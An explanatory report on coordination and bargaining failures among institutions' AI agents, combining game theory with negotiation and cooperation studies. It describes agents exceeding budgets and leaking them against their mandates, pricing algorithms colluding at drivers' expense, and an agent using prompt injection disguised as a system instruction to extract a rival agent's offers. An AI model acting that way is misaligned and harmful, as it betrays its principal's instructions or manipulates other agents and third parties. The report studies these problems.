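# Coordination and bargaining failures among AI agents that act for institutions

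## Institutions, their AI agents and the games they play

Companies, public agencies and other institutions have begun to let AI agents deal with one another on their behalf. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), defines an AI agent as a software system that uses a large language model (a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text) to plan and take its own actions towards goals set by people. When agents from several institutions take part in the same negotiation, wait in the same queue or draw on the same pool of resources, what each institution gets depends on what all the agents do. Even if every agent follows its instructions, the result may be worse for everyone than another they could have reached. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others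 choose, can be used to analyze such outcomes.

### Three cases

A buyer and a supplier can negotiate a contract through AI agents. One agent proposes a quantity and a payment, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer, until they agree or stop. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 such negotiations between language models. The buyer's agent had information about demand for the product that the supplier's agent lacked. Both firms stood to gain from a deal, though each would gain more on its own terms, and in the main experiments every extra round reduced both firms' gains. Firms already use such agents, including Walmart, which uses them for small contracts with its suppliers.

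In another setting, several firms' agents never meet but prepare claims, applications or objections for the same public office, which has limited staff to read them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that law firms and claims companies have a commercial reason to do this, since a claims company takes a share of whatever its clients win. They collected 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand for government services to AI. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person handled the rest of the process. The surges came from the public at large, not only from firms. The setting in which agents act for every firm is therefore partly a projection, and the cases cannot show how much of any surge AI caused.

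In the last case, four electricity users share a store of energy that refills over time, and each has an agent instructed to keep its own user's supply going. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Draining the Energy Commons*, with four copies of the same model in each run. The agents preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate, they drew the reserve down and left themselves with less electricity in later rounds, although the researchers could calculate a pattern of use that would have sustained it. The researchers suggest that the same problem can arise with computing capacity, or with any service that limits how many requests it handles.

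### Payoffs, surplus and equilibrium

An agent's principal is the institution it acts for. The agent's mandate is the set of goals, limits and instructions that the principal gives it. For example, a mandate might be to buy 5,000 units before the end of the month, pay no more than 20 euros apiece, and keep the sales forecast confidential. A payoff is a number that represents what an outcome is worth to a principal. The agent has only the mandate to work from, so if the mandate misstates what the institution wants, the agent plays a game with somewhat different payoffs from its principal's.

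If a consignment is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the supplier 70 to make, a deal creates a surplus of 30, the buyer's value minus the supplier's cost. The price determines how they split it. At a price of 80, the buyer gains 20 and the supplier 10; at 95, the buyer gains 5 and the supplier 25. In practice, each side knows only its own figure and has reason to hide it. Facts that affect the payoffs and are known to only one party are called private information.

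The remaining terms are easier to explain with a case in which neither firm has private information. The two firms must exchange orders and invoices electronically, and each firm's agent picks a document format without seeing the other's choice. Using the same format saves both firms work, and the new format saves more than the old one. The numbers are invented, and the buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

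| | Supplier's agent: new format | Supplier's agent: old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent: new format** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer's agent: old format** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the upper left cell, an agent that switched to the old format alone would reduce its principal's payoff from 2 to 0, so neither agent has a reason to switch. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The lower right cell, where both agents use the old format, is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would reduce its principal's payoff from 1 to 0. An outcome is inefficient when at least one party prefers some other available outcome and no party opposes it. The lower right cell is inefficient because both firms would prefer the upper left, but neither agent can move them there alone.

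### Four orders of payoffs, four games

The payoffs in such a table can be any numbers, but much about the game depends only on their order. We call one action "cooperate" and the other "defect". In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each party gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). If choosing the new format counts as cooperating, the table above has R at 2, P at 1, and T and S at 0. Other orders give other games, four of which recur whenever institutions deal with each other. The orders for the stag hunt and chicken follow *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), where chicken is called snowdrift.

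| Game | Order of payoffs | How two institutions might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Each firm gains by padding its filings whatever its rival does, and both do worse if both pad than if neither does |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | A move to a shared system pays best if both firms make it, and a firm that moves alone does worst |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Each side does best by standing firm against a side that yields, and both do worst if neither yields |
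| Battle of the sexes | Either match beats any mismatch, but the parties rank the two matches differently | Both firms want one contract template, and each prefers its own |

The games' names come from stories about people. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each a reward for confessing. Two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch rabbits alone. Two drivers race head-on, and whoever swerves loses face. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a sports event. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, if the couple attend the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they end up apart. Because the two rank the meetings differently, no single value of R applies to both, so *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) treats this game as the only asymmetric one of the four.

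The three symmetric games differ only in how their payoffs are ranked. Swapping the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives a stag hunt, and swapping the bottom two gives chicken, so a modest change in circumstances can move two institutions from one game into another. Suppose two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 4 if it pads its filings while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both pad, and 0 if it holds back while its rival pads. If the office then charges 1.5 for every padded filing, the payoff for padding alone falls to 2.5 and the payoff for mutual padding to 0.5. Mutual restraint, still worth 3, now has the highest payoff, and the firms are in a stag hunt. The firms' character and their agents' skill are unchanged, but each agent's best choice, which used to be the same whatever the rival did, now depends on what it expects the rival to do.

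### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an AI safety report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these problems by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share an objective fail to cooperate even though cooperation is desirable. Their objective must be strictly the same, as it is for members of a team that wins or loses together. Two agents that want a prize only one of them can win do not meet this condition. Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they trained further on driving rules. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, a convention they attribute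 to India. Although each model correctly followed the rules it was trained on, together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

Conflict here means a failure of cooperation between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. This is broader than the ordinary sense of the word, since it covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Examples include lawsuits, wars and the depletion of a common natural resource.

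Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted, typically because it harms a third party. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. This benefited the stations at drivers' expense.

All three cases above count as conflict. A buyer and a supplier who would both gain from a contract but disagree over the price have mixed motives, so their failure to reach a deal is a conflict in this sense even if their agents stay courteous. The firms that file with one office also have differing goals, since each wants its own case read soon and carefully. If heavier filing lengthens the wait for all of them, they are in conflict even if they have never exchanged a message. Whether restraint among them is desirable depends on what they file. Agreeing to send fewer and shorter complaints would relieve the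 office, but agreeing to submit fewer bids for a public contract would be collusion.

The energy reserve is a conflict by the same test, but sources label such cases differently, so the payoffs are a safer guide than the labels. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the reserve's depletion a "coordination failure". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a summary that sorts risks by how much governance the agents' owners share. It lists the depletion of a shared resource under failures of infrastructure and environment, but gives the tragedy of the commons as an example of a failure of incentives.

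Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome that people want, and greater skill does not change that. If they are right, institutions cannot just wait for better models, because separate institutions seldom have identical objectives. Bargaining may be a partial exception, because the more capable models in Liang and Xu's negotiations created more value for the two sides together.

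### What counts as a failure

A coordination or bargaining failure occurs when the parties miss an available outcome that at least one of them would have preferred and none would have opposed. Two other problems look similar but call for different remedies.

Some failures among agents are plain errors, not coordination or bargaining failures. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the whole group then tried to recover the list, even after people told them it had never existed. The agents' interests did not clash. A failure is an error if it would disappear with faultless agents that had the same mandates. The format table shows a real coordination failure, because two faultless agents that cannot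 confer may still end up on the old format, each expecting the other to use it.

The other is a deal that is bad for only one side. Suppose the buyer's agent mistakenly agrees to pay 105 for the earlier consignment, which is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the supplier 70. The buyer loses 5 and should have refused the deal. But the supplier gains 35, so the two firms together still gain the full surplus of 30. Any lower price, or no deal at all, would leave the supplier worse off, so the contract is efficient by the definition above. The buyer still has a grievance against its own agent, and perhaps against the supplier.

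Experiments need to measure missed gains for both sides separately from bad results for one side. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) compares contracts negotiated by pairs of language models against the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In settings without chance events, the contracts came fairly close to the frontier, and some lay on it. In settings with a lot of chance, the agents did not reliably get there, and none of the contracts contained a clause for changed circumstances. Separately, 15.1% of the deals made an agent worse off. Liang and Xu likewise distinguish between the value lost to delay, contracts that lose money for one party, and who gets the larger share. Delay counts as a missed gain for both sides because the same contract in the first round would have given both firms more.

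Private information makes it harder to say what deal was available, because someone who knew everything both firms know could name a good contract, but the negotiators cannot. Liang and Xu therefore use two yardsticks: the largest surplus that the situation allows, and the result that fully rational negotiators would reach with the information the agents had. If even those negotiators would fall short of the largest surplus, that shortfall comes from the private information rather than from the agents.

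The energy reserve is a borderline case between coordination failure and plain error. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that the reserve would survive if each user considered only its own service but valued each later round at 95% of the one before. So rivalry between the users did not by itself force the depletion, and the agents behaved more like users who hardly care about later rounds. An agent with more foresight would have served its own principal better, which suggests error. But one such agent among three short-sighted ones would probably not have saved the reserve, and in that respect the users shared the problem.

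## How an institution's instructions shape its agent's bargaining

The simplest way for an institution to instruct its bargaining agent is to give it the institution's own goal. Economists have found that an institution can sometimes do better by giving its agent a tougher goal than its own, which they call strategic delegation. This works only if the other side knows the agent's instructions and the agent follows them, and neither is certain with AI agents.

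### Strategic delegation

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a negotiator who plainly cannot accept less than a certain sum leaves the other side to choose between paying it and getting no deal. Anyone can claim to have such a limit, so the claim alone is not very convincing. It becomes believable if the negotiator is an agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. Schelling added that an agent may have its own reason to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to take a claim to court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

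Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) models competing firms whose owners can pay managers partly for sales instead of for profit alone. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager who earns more from higher sales will produce more, and a rival who knows this will cut back. The owner then earns more than with a manager who seeks only profit. But the rival's owner has the same incentive, and when both owners pay for sales, output rises, the price falls and both earn less than if neither had. If the firms compete on price instead, the result reverses, and owners do better with managers who keep prices high.

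Delegation can also help both sides. In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed that when principals can see each other's contracts with their agents, they can write contracts that make cooperating each agent's best choice. The principals can then reach efficient outcomes that they could not have sustained by playing the game themselves.

### A minimum share of 40 or 60

In a hypothetical negotiation, a buyer and a supplier have a surplus of 100 to split. Each firm's reservation value, the smallest share it would accept rather than walk away, is zero. Before the agents meet, each firm writes a minimum share of either 40 or 60 into its agent's mandate. The agents can see each other's minimums and never accept less than their own. If the minimums add up to 100 or less, each agent gets its minimum and they split the rest equally. Otherwise, the negotiation ends in an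 impasse, with no deal.

| | Supplier's minimum: 40 | Supplier's minimum: 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's minimum: 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Buyer's minimum: 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If setting 40 counts as cooperating, T is 60, R is 50, S is 40 and P is 0, which is the order of payoffs in chicken. A firm should set 60 if it expects the other to set 40, and 40 if it expects the other to set 60, because 40 is better than nothing. The two outcomes where one firm sets 60 and the other sets 40 are therefore Nash equilibria. They favor different firms, but both are efficient because they use up the whole surplus. The only inefficient outcome is the impasse, where both firms set 60 and get nothing.

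The firms play this game before their agents exchange any messages. If both set 60, the agents can carry out their mandates perfectly and still fail to reach a deal, however skilled they are, so it would be a mistake to blame them for the impasse.

How often would this happen? If the firms choose at the same moment and have no way to tell which of them will yield, there is a third equilibrium in which each chooses at random. Let p be the probability that a firm sets 60. The other firm is willing to choose at random only if its two options are worth the same on average:

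60 × (1 − p) = 50 × (1 − p) + 40 × p

This gives p = 0.2, so both firms set a minimum of 60 in 4% of cases. Each firm gets 48 on average, compared with 50 if both had modest mandates. The loss grows quickly as the available mandates move further apart. With minimums of 20 and 80, the same calculation gives p = 0.6, so 36% of negotiations end in an impasse and each firm averages 32.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of AI agents as a game between the parties that deploy them, and show that the game's equilibria can be collectively harmful.

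### Mandates that are hidden or easy to change

The example assumes that each agent can see the other's minimum. Suppose instead that the mandates are hidden, and that the buyer sets a minimum of 60 and the supplier sets 40. The buyer's agent can announce that it cannot go below 60, but an agent with a minimum of 40 could send the same message. The announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody and sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff. If the supplier's agent does not believe the announcement, it may hold out for an equal split, and the buyer's agent will then have to walk away. The buyer gets nothing, whereas it would have received 50 if it had set a minimum of 40.

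A hidden minimum of 60 can still benefit the buyer if the supplier's agent happens to concede. But the buyer can no longer make it concede by choosing 60, because the supplier's agent cannot respond to a number it does not know.

A visible mandate also loses its force if the principal can revise it. If the buyer publishes a minimum of 60 but can lower it during the talks, the supplier can set 60 as well and wait, since the buyer would rather come down to 40 than get nothing. If the buyer's minimum is fixed, the supplier does best to set 40. So the firm that first publishes a minimum it cannot change has the advantage. If both firms fix 60 before either hears of the other's decision, they cannot reach a deal.

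An AI agent's mandate is usually text that the other side does not see and that the principal can rewrite in seconds. By itself it is a poor commitment in Schelling's sense, though commitment devices, which make a promise or threat binding on whoever made it, could change that. The text can also leak, which is worse for some principals than for others. If two firms are dividing 100, a firm with a minimum of 60 would want the other side to learn it, but a firm with a minimum of 40 would not, because an opponent that knows the figure can demand the other 60.

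### The MIT negotiation competition

A competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much instructions change what an agent achieves. In it, 278 people wrote prompts, the written instructions that a language model works from, for agents that then negotiated with one another 180,098 times. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A standard opening line told the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the participant's advice, so differences between the agents came from the prompts.

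In the first round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair, and each agent met every other agent in both roles.

The prompts strongly affected how often the agents reached a deal. In the rental exercise, individual agents closed between 39% and 87% of their negotiations, with an average of 63%. The averages for the other exercises were 68% for the chair, 69% for the employment contract and 75% for the table.

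In the employment exercise, the two sides together earned about 4,300 points from a deal, with little variation between deals, and 1,000 from an impasse. When one pair of agents created less value than another, it was nearly always because they had failed to agree rather than because they had agreed on a wasteful contract.

Vaccaro and colleagues then had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in all four exercises. In the rental exercise, where agents earned an average of 1,900 points for their own side, a warmth score 50 points higher was associated with earning about 225 more. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, it was associated with earning about 90 fewer, so the warmer agents' overall advantage came from reaching more agreements.

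Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any exercise. When there was a deal, dominance increased what the agent earned in the chair and employment exercises but not in the other two. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations, so other factors accounted for most of the difference between good and bad prompts.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the study, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it had trouble claiming value. But the prompt was cold as well as forceful, and the study's statistics link impasses to a lack of warmth, not to dominance. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well with a prompt that combined building rapport with getting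 as much value as possible from the deal.

One result resembles the game of chicken between principals. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant after seeing how their first agents ranked, even though warmer agents had done better in the first round. The researchers think competitive pressure may explain the change. The competition did not test strategic delegation, because opponents could not see the prompts. Each prompt also had to work for any role, so entrants could not set a minimum for a particular deal.

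### Project Deal and *Agentic Interactions*

Instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with real goods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

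Three other markets ran in parallel for comparison. In two of the four, people were randomly assigned an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

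The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku agent. If institutions are no better at noticing, a firm could lose money on every contract without suspecting its agent, although a procurement department would at least have past prices to compare with.

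Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether their items sold or to what they paid for purchases. As sellers, they did get about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. These sellers may have owned more expensive things, or they may have asked more for similar things. If they asked more for similar things, their instructions did affect the sale price, through the asking price rather than the agent's tone.

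The null result is also only weak evidence that aggressive instructions don't affect price. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that they led buyers to pay between $3 less and $4.50 more. That range includes an effect as large as that of having the better model. The experiment assigned models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly bargainers may have differed in other ways.

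Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that differences between principals carry over to their agents. People in an experimental marketplace wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers or sellers, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. According to Imas, the outcomes were if anything more spread out than when people bargained for themselves, although agents might be expected to even out the differences between good and bad negotiators.

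The principals' gender and personality helped explain the outcomes, though the agents had no information about either. *Agentic Interactions* reports that these effects were sometimes the reverse of those in bargaining between humans. The traits presumably acted through the instructions, because those were what the principals contributed. People also varied in what the researchers call machine fluency, the ability to write instructions that get an agent to pursue what its principal wants.

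According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, prompts that only set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, are bad, and prompts with a rich set of instructions are good. In the theory of the minimum share, the whole mandate is a single number, which may be a poor mandate for a language model.

### Why the studies disagree about instructions

The studies probably disagree in large part because they varied different things. The MIT participants wrote whole strategies and had days to test and refine them on a model that the researchers had picked for following prompts closely. Anthropic estimated the effect of one feature of the instructions, whether a person had asked for aggressive bargaining in an interview of less than ten minutes. A single feature had a small effect in the MIT data too. An extra 50 points of dominance brought an agent about $3 more in the chair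 exercise, where the average was $27.64. Researchers can detect an effect of that size with tens of thousands of negotiations, but Project Deal could easily have missed it.

An impasse also mattered more in the MIT competition than in Anthropic's marketplace. Two agents in the competition had one chance to agree, and an agent selling a chair got no credit if the talks failed. In the marketplace, a seller who failed to agree with one colleague could try another. Since warmth helped mainly by preventing impasses, it would probably help less in such a market. For the same reason, it would probably help a firm with many possible suppliers less than a firm tied to one.

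Stronger models may also have bargaining habits that instructions do little to change. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiators with four language models and found that the humans adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models made offers at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, whatever their leverage or the context. Such habits would fit Anthropic's result, but Anthropic's published estimates of the effect of aggressive instructions do not separate Opus from Haiku, so they cannot show whether the stronger model was less responsive.

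All this affects how far results from one set of principals apply to another. Liang and Xu, for example, gave their agents a fixed payoff objective, which isolates the agents' competence but leaves out the effect of how well an institution writes its instructions.

### Agents that break their mandates

An agent with a secret minimum of 60 can make it useless by settling for 50 or by revealing it. Both kinds of failure occurred in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models bargained over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Its instructions were to get the lowest price it could, reject anything over budget, and not reveal the budget unless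 necessary.

| Model | Purchases over budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The two weakest models broke their limits most often, but OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator of the nine, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Some violations resulted from the experiment's design, which included budgets below the wholesale cost. In those cases, any deal had to break at least one side's limit. An impasse was then the correct result, though some weaker buyer's agents kept asking for a lower price until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

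Many buyer's agents also revealed their budgets when the seller's agent asked. The seller's agent then based its offers on that figure, even when it was higher than the retail price, and some buyer's agents accepted. A generous budget also hurt buyers who didn't pay above retail, because their agents tended to accept the first price within the budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the least favorable budget level than at the most favorable. An institution that tells its agent the most it could pay may therefore pay more than it needs to.

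In these cases the agent volunteered the information, but in the MIT competition an agent called "Inject+Voss" extracted it by prompt injection, which hides instructions to a model inside an ordinary message. It sent what looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from first to last and promising that the answer would stay private. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its counterparts. An institution whose agent falls for this has lost control over what the other side knows, however carefully it wrote the mandate.

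Zhu and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to o3, all since replaced by newer ones, so their percentages are a poor guide to the agents an institution would use now. Newer tests measure more directly whether an agent serves its principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can close every deal and still violate all its duties to the person it represents, which the usual measures, agreement rate and surplus, would not reveal. It names two other 2026 tests, PrincipalBench and SocialReasoning-Bench, that score agents on faults such as leaking information or giving in. Both use a language model as the opponent, so an agent's score depends partly on which model it faces, and neither measures the harm a leak does. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* replaces that opponent with fixed rules, under which the same disclosure changes the available terms by the same amount for every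 agent.

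## The prisoner's dilemma: when each side gains by defecting

Two hospitals buy infusion fluid from the same supplier, and each has an agent instructed to keep its wards stocked. Each hospital needs 100 crates this month, but the supplier expects to have only 120, and it divides scarce stock in proportion to orders. If both agents order 100, each hospital receives 60 crates. If one orders 200 and the other 100, the first hospital receives 80 and the second 40. If both order 200, each receives 60 again.

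The agents order before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. If production recovers, a hospital that ordered 200 crates has to take and pay for all of them. Both hospitals are worse off when both inflate their orders than when both order honestly, because they get the same shares but run a greater risk of unwanted stock. The payoffs below are invented but follow this ranking, with Hospital A's payoff listed first.

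| | Hospital B's agent: honest order | Hospital B's agent: inflated order |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A's agent: honest order** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Hospital A's agent: inflated order** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B's agent orders honestly, A's agent gets 5 by inflating and 3 by ordering honestly. If B's agent inflates, A's agent gets 2 by inflating and 0 by ordering honestly. Inflating is a dominant action, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The same holds for B, so both agents inflate and each hospital gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had ordered honestly. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 make this a prisoner's dilemma.

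A promise to order honestly would not help, because it is not binding and the agent that made it would still gain by inflating its order. More capable agents would not help either, since neither agent has made a mistake. Submission races and the overuse of shared reserves can involve the same incentive with more players.

### The rationing game

The hospital case simplifies the rationing game, a model from Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). In their version, any number of identical retailers order from a manufacturer with uncertain output. Each retailer pays a cost p for every unit of demand it cannot meet and h for every unit left over. If supply were unlimited, a retailer would do best to order the quantity that covers demand with probability p/(p + h). With a shortage cost of 9 and a leftover cost of 1, it would order enough to meet demand 90%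 of the time.

At that quantity, one more delivered unit is worth nothing on average, because the expected saving from avoided shortages equals the expected cost of leftovers. But when scarce stock is rationed, a retailer receives less than it ordered, so another unit is worth having, and a larger order brings a larger share. Lee and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on demand and output, every retailer then orders more in equilibrium than it would with unlimited supply. The manufacturer also suffers, because it can no longer tell from the orders how much its customers need.

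People behave much as the model predicts. ZLC, a logistics institute in Spain, describes laboratory experiments in which fewer than 10% of orders were truthful under proportional rationing. Under a uniform rule, which divides stock equally and gives the other customers whatever a small customer does not want, 45% were truthful, even though honesty was the best strategy.

A supplier can also ration by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. A buyer then gains nothing by inflating its order, although a hospital whose need has just risen gets too little. Lee and colleagues describe another remedy, a contract that lets a buyer change its forecast by at most 30% at first, and later by at most 15%, before the forecast becomes a binding order.

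### Repeated orders

Hospitals reorder every month, so their agents can punish inflated orders. Suppose each agent orders honestly until the other inflates an order, and then inflates its own orders in every later month. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Whether it deters inflated orders depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. δ can also stand for the probability that another round will follow.

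An agent that always orders honestly earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that inflates now earns T once and P in every round after that. Honesty is at least as good if:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3

An agent that inflates gains 2 now but loses 1 in every later round, so inflating is better only if the agent gives later rounds little weight. At a discount factor of 0.8, the total discounted payoff is 15 for honesty and 13 for inflating. At 0.5, it is 6 for honesty and 7 for inflating.

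Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result and notes that everyone always defecting remains an equilibrium. If two agents each expect inflation from the other, both will inflate, and their expectations will prove correct every month.

A known last round undermines the threat of punishment. If the supply contract ends in December, neither agent can punish an inflated December order, so both inflate their orders. Both can foresee this in November, when honesty would no longer improve the December outcome, so they inflate their November orders too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier month. An uncertain end avoids this problem, so Tewolde and colleagues decided at random after each round whether to play another.

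Retaliation also requires an agent to know what the other did. If a hospital orders 100 crates and receives 40, its rival may have ordered 200, or the supplier may have produced only 80 crates for two honest customers. Permanent retaliation could therefore end cooperation because of a temporary production shortfall. If inflated orders are detected only with probability q, and honest orders are never mistaken for inflated ones, the threshold in this example rises to 2/(2 + q). It is 0.8 when half of inflated orders are detected and about 0.95 when one in ten is.

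Finally, the other participants must be able to punish whoever inflated. A hospital is still recognizable after it changes software. But on an open marketplace, a firm could cheat through one agent account, close it and return under another. If no one can link the accounts, the firm loses nothing in later rounds, so it gains by defecting, as it would in a one-round game.

### How current models play

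*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. The main prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each side 3 and mutual defection paid each side 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its counterpart got 0. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". The prompt gave the number of rounds, so backward induction predicts no cooperation.

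The models were similar in competitive games such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three of the models. Its last three columns pool the prisoner's dilemma with related games, such as those in which players pay into a common fund.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other side cooperated | After the other side defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
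| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

The overall rates are not quite comparable. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played both one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing. A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative against friendlier opponents. That may account for part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper and frontier models, which Affonso attributes to capability. It is fairer to compare how models respond to a cooperative move, and on that measure the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is just as large.

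Cooperation rates also changed between model versions. They fell across OpenAI's small "Mini" models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. They rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. An institution that upgrades its agent's model may therefore change how the agent treats a long-standing partner, even if the mandate stays the same. Newer models are already in use, so this finding should stay relevant longer than the percentages.

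Models that look similar in earlier rounds behave differently in the last one. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round dilemma against scripted opponents. When the opponent had been generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if the opponent had started with a good reputation, but in Affonso's test, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. The two tests used different opponents and prompts, so a model's last-round behavior in one test may not carry over to another. A counterparty that knew which model it faced could still time its defection accordingly.

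Tewolde and colleagues tested six model set-ups in four dilemmas and told each to maximize its own points. In a single round, every recent model almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the single-round average was 0.07. The average rose to 0.59 when models played repeatedly with the same partner and didn't know when the game would end. It was 0.32 when partners changed every round but could see each other's records, and fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of earlier partners. Full cooperation is theoretically possible with these fuller records, so the models used them poorly.

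Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users switch to better-performing models. This switching favored whichever behavior the rules rewarded. Cooperation became nearly complete in repeated games, while payoffs fell further in single rounds.

### Stronger reasoning and cooperation

Some 2025 studies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than other models, but the evidence from 2026 does not support a general rule. In single-round games run by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning on or off. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on stories about high-stakes choices and found no clear relation between a model's capability and how well the parties did as a group.

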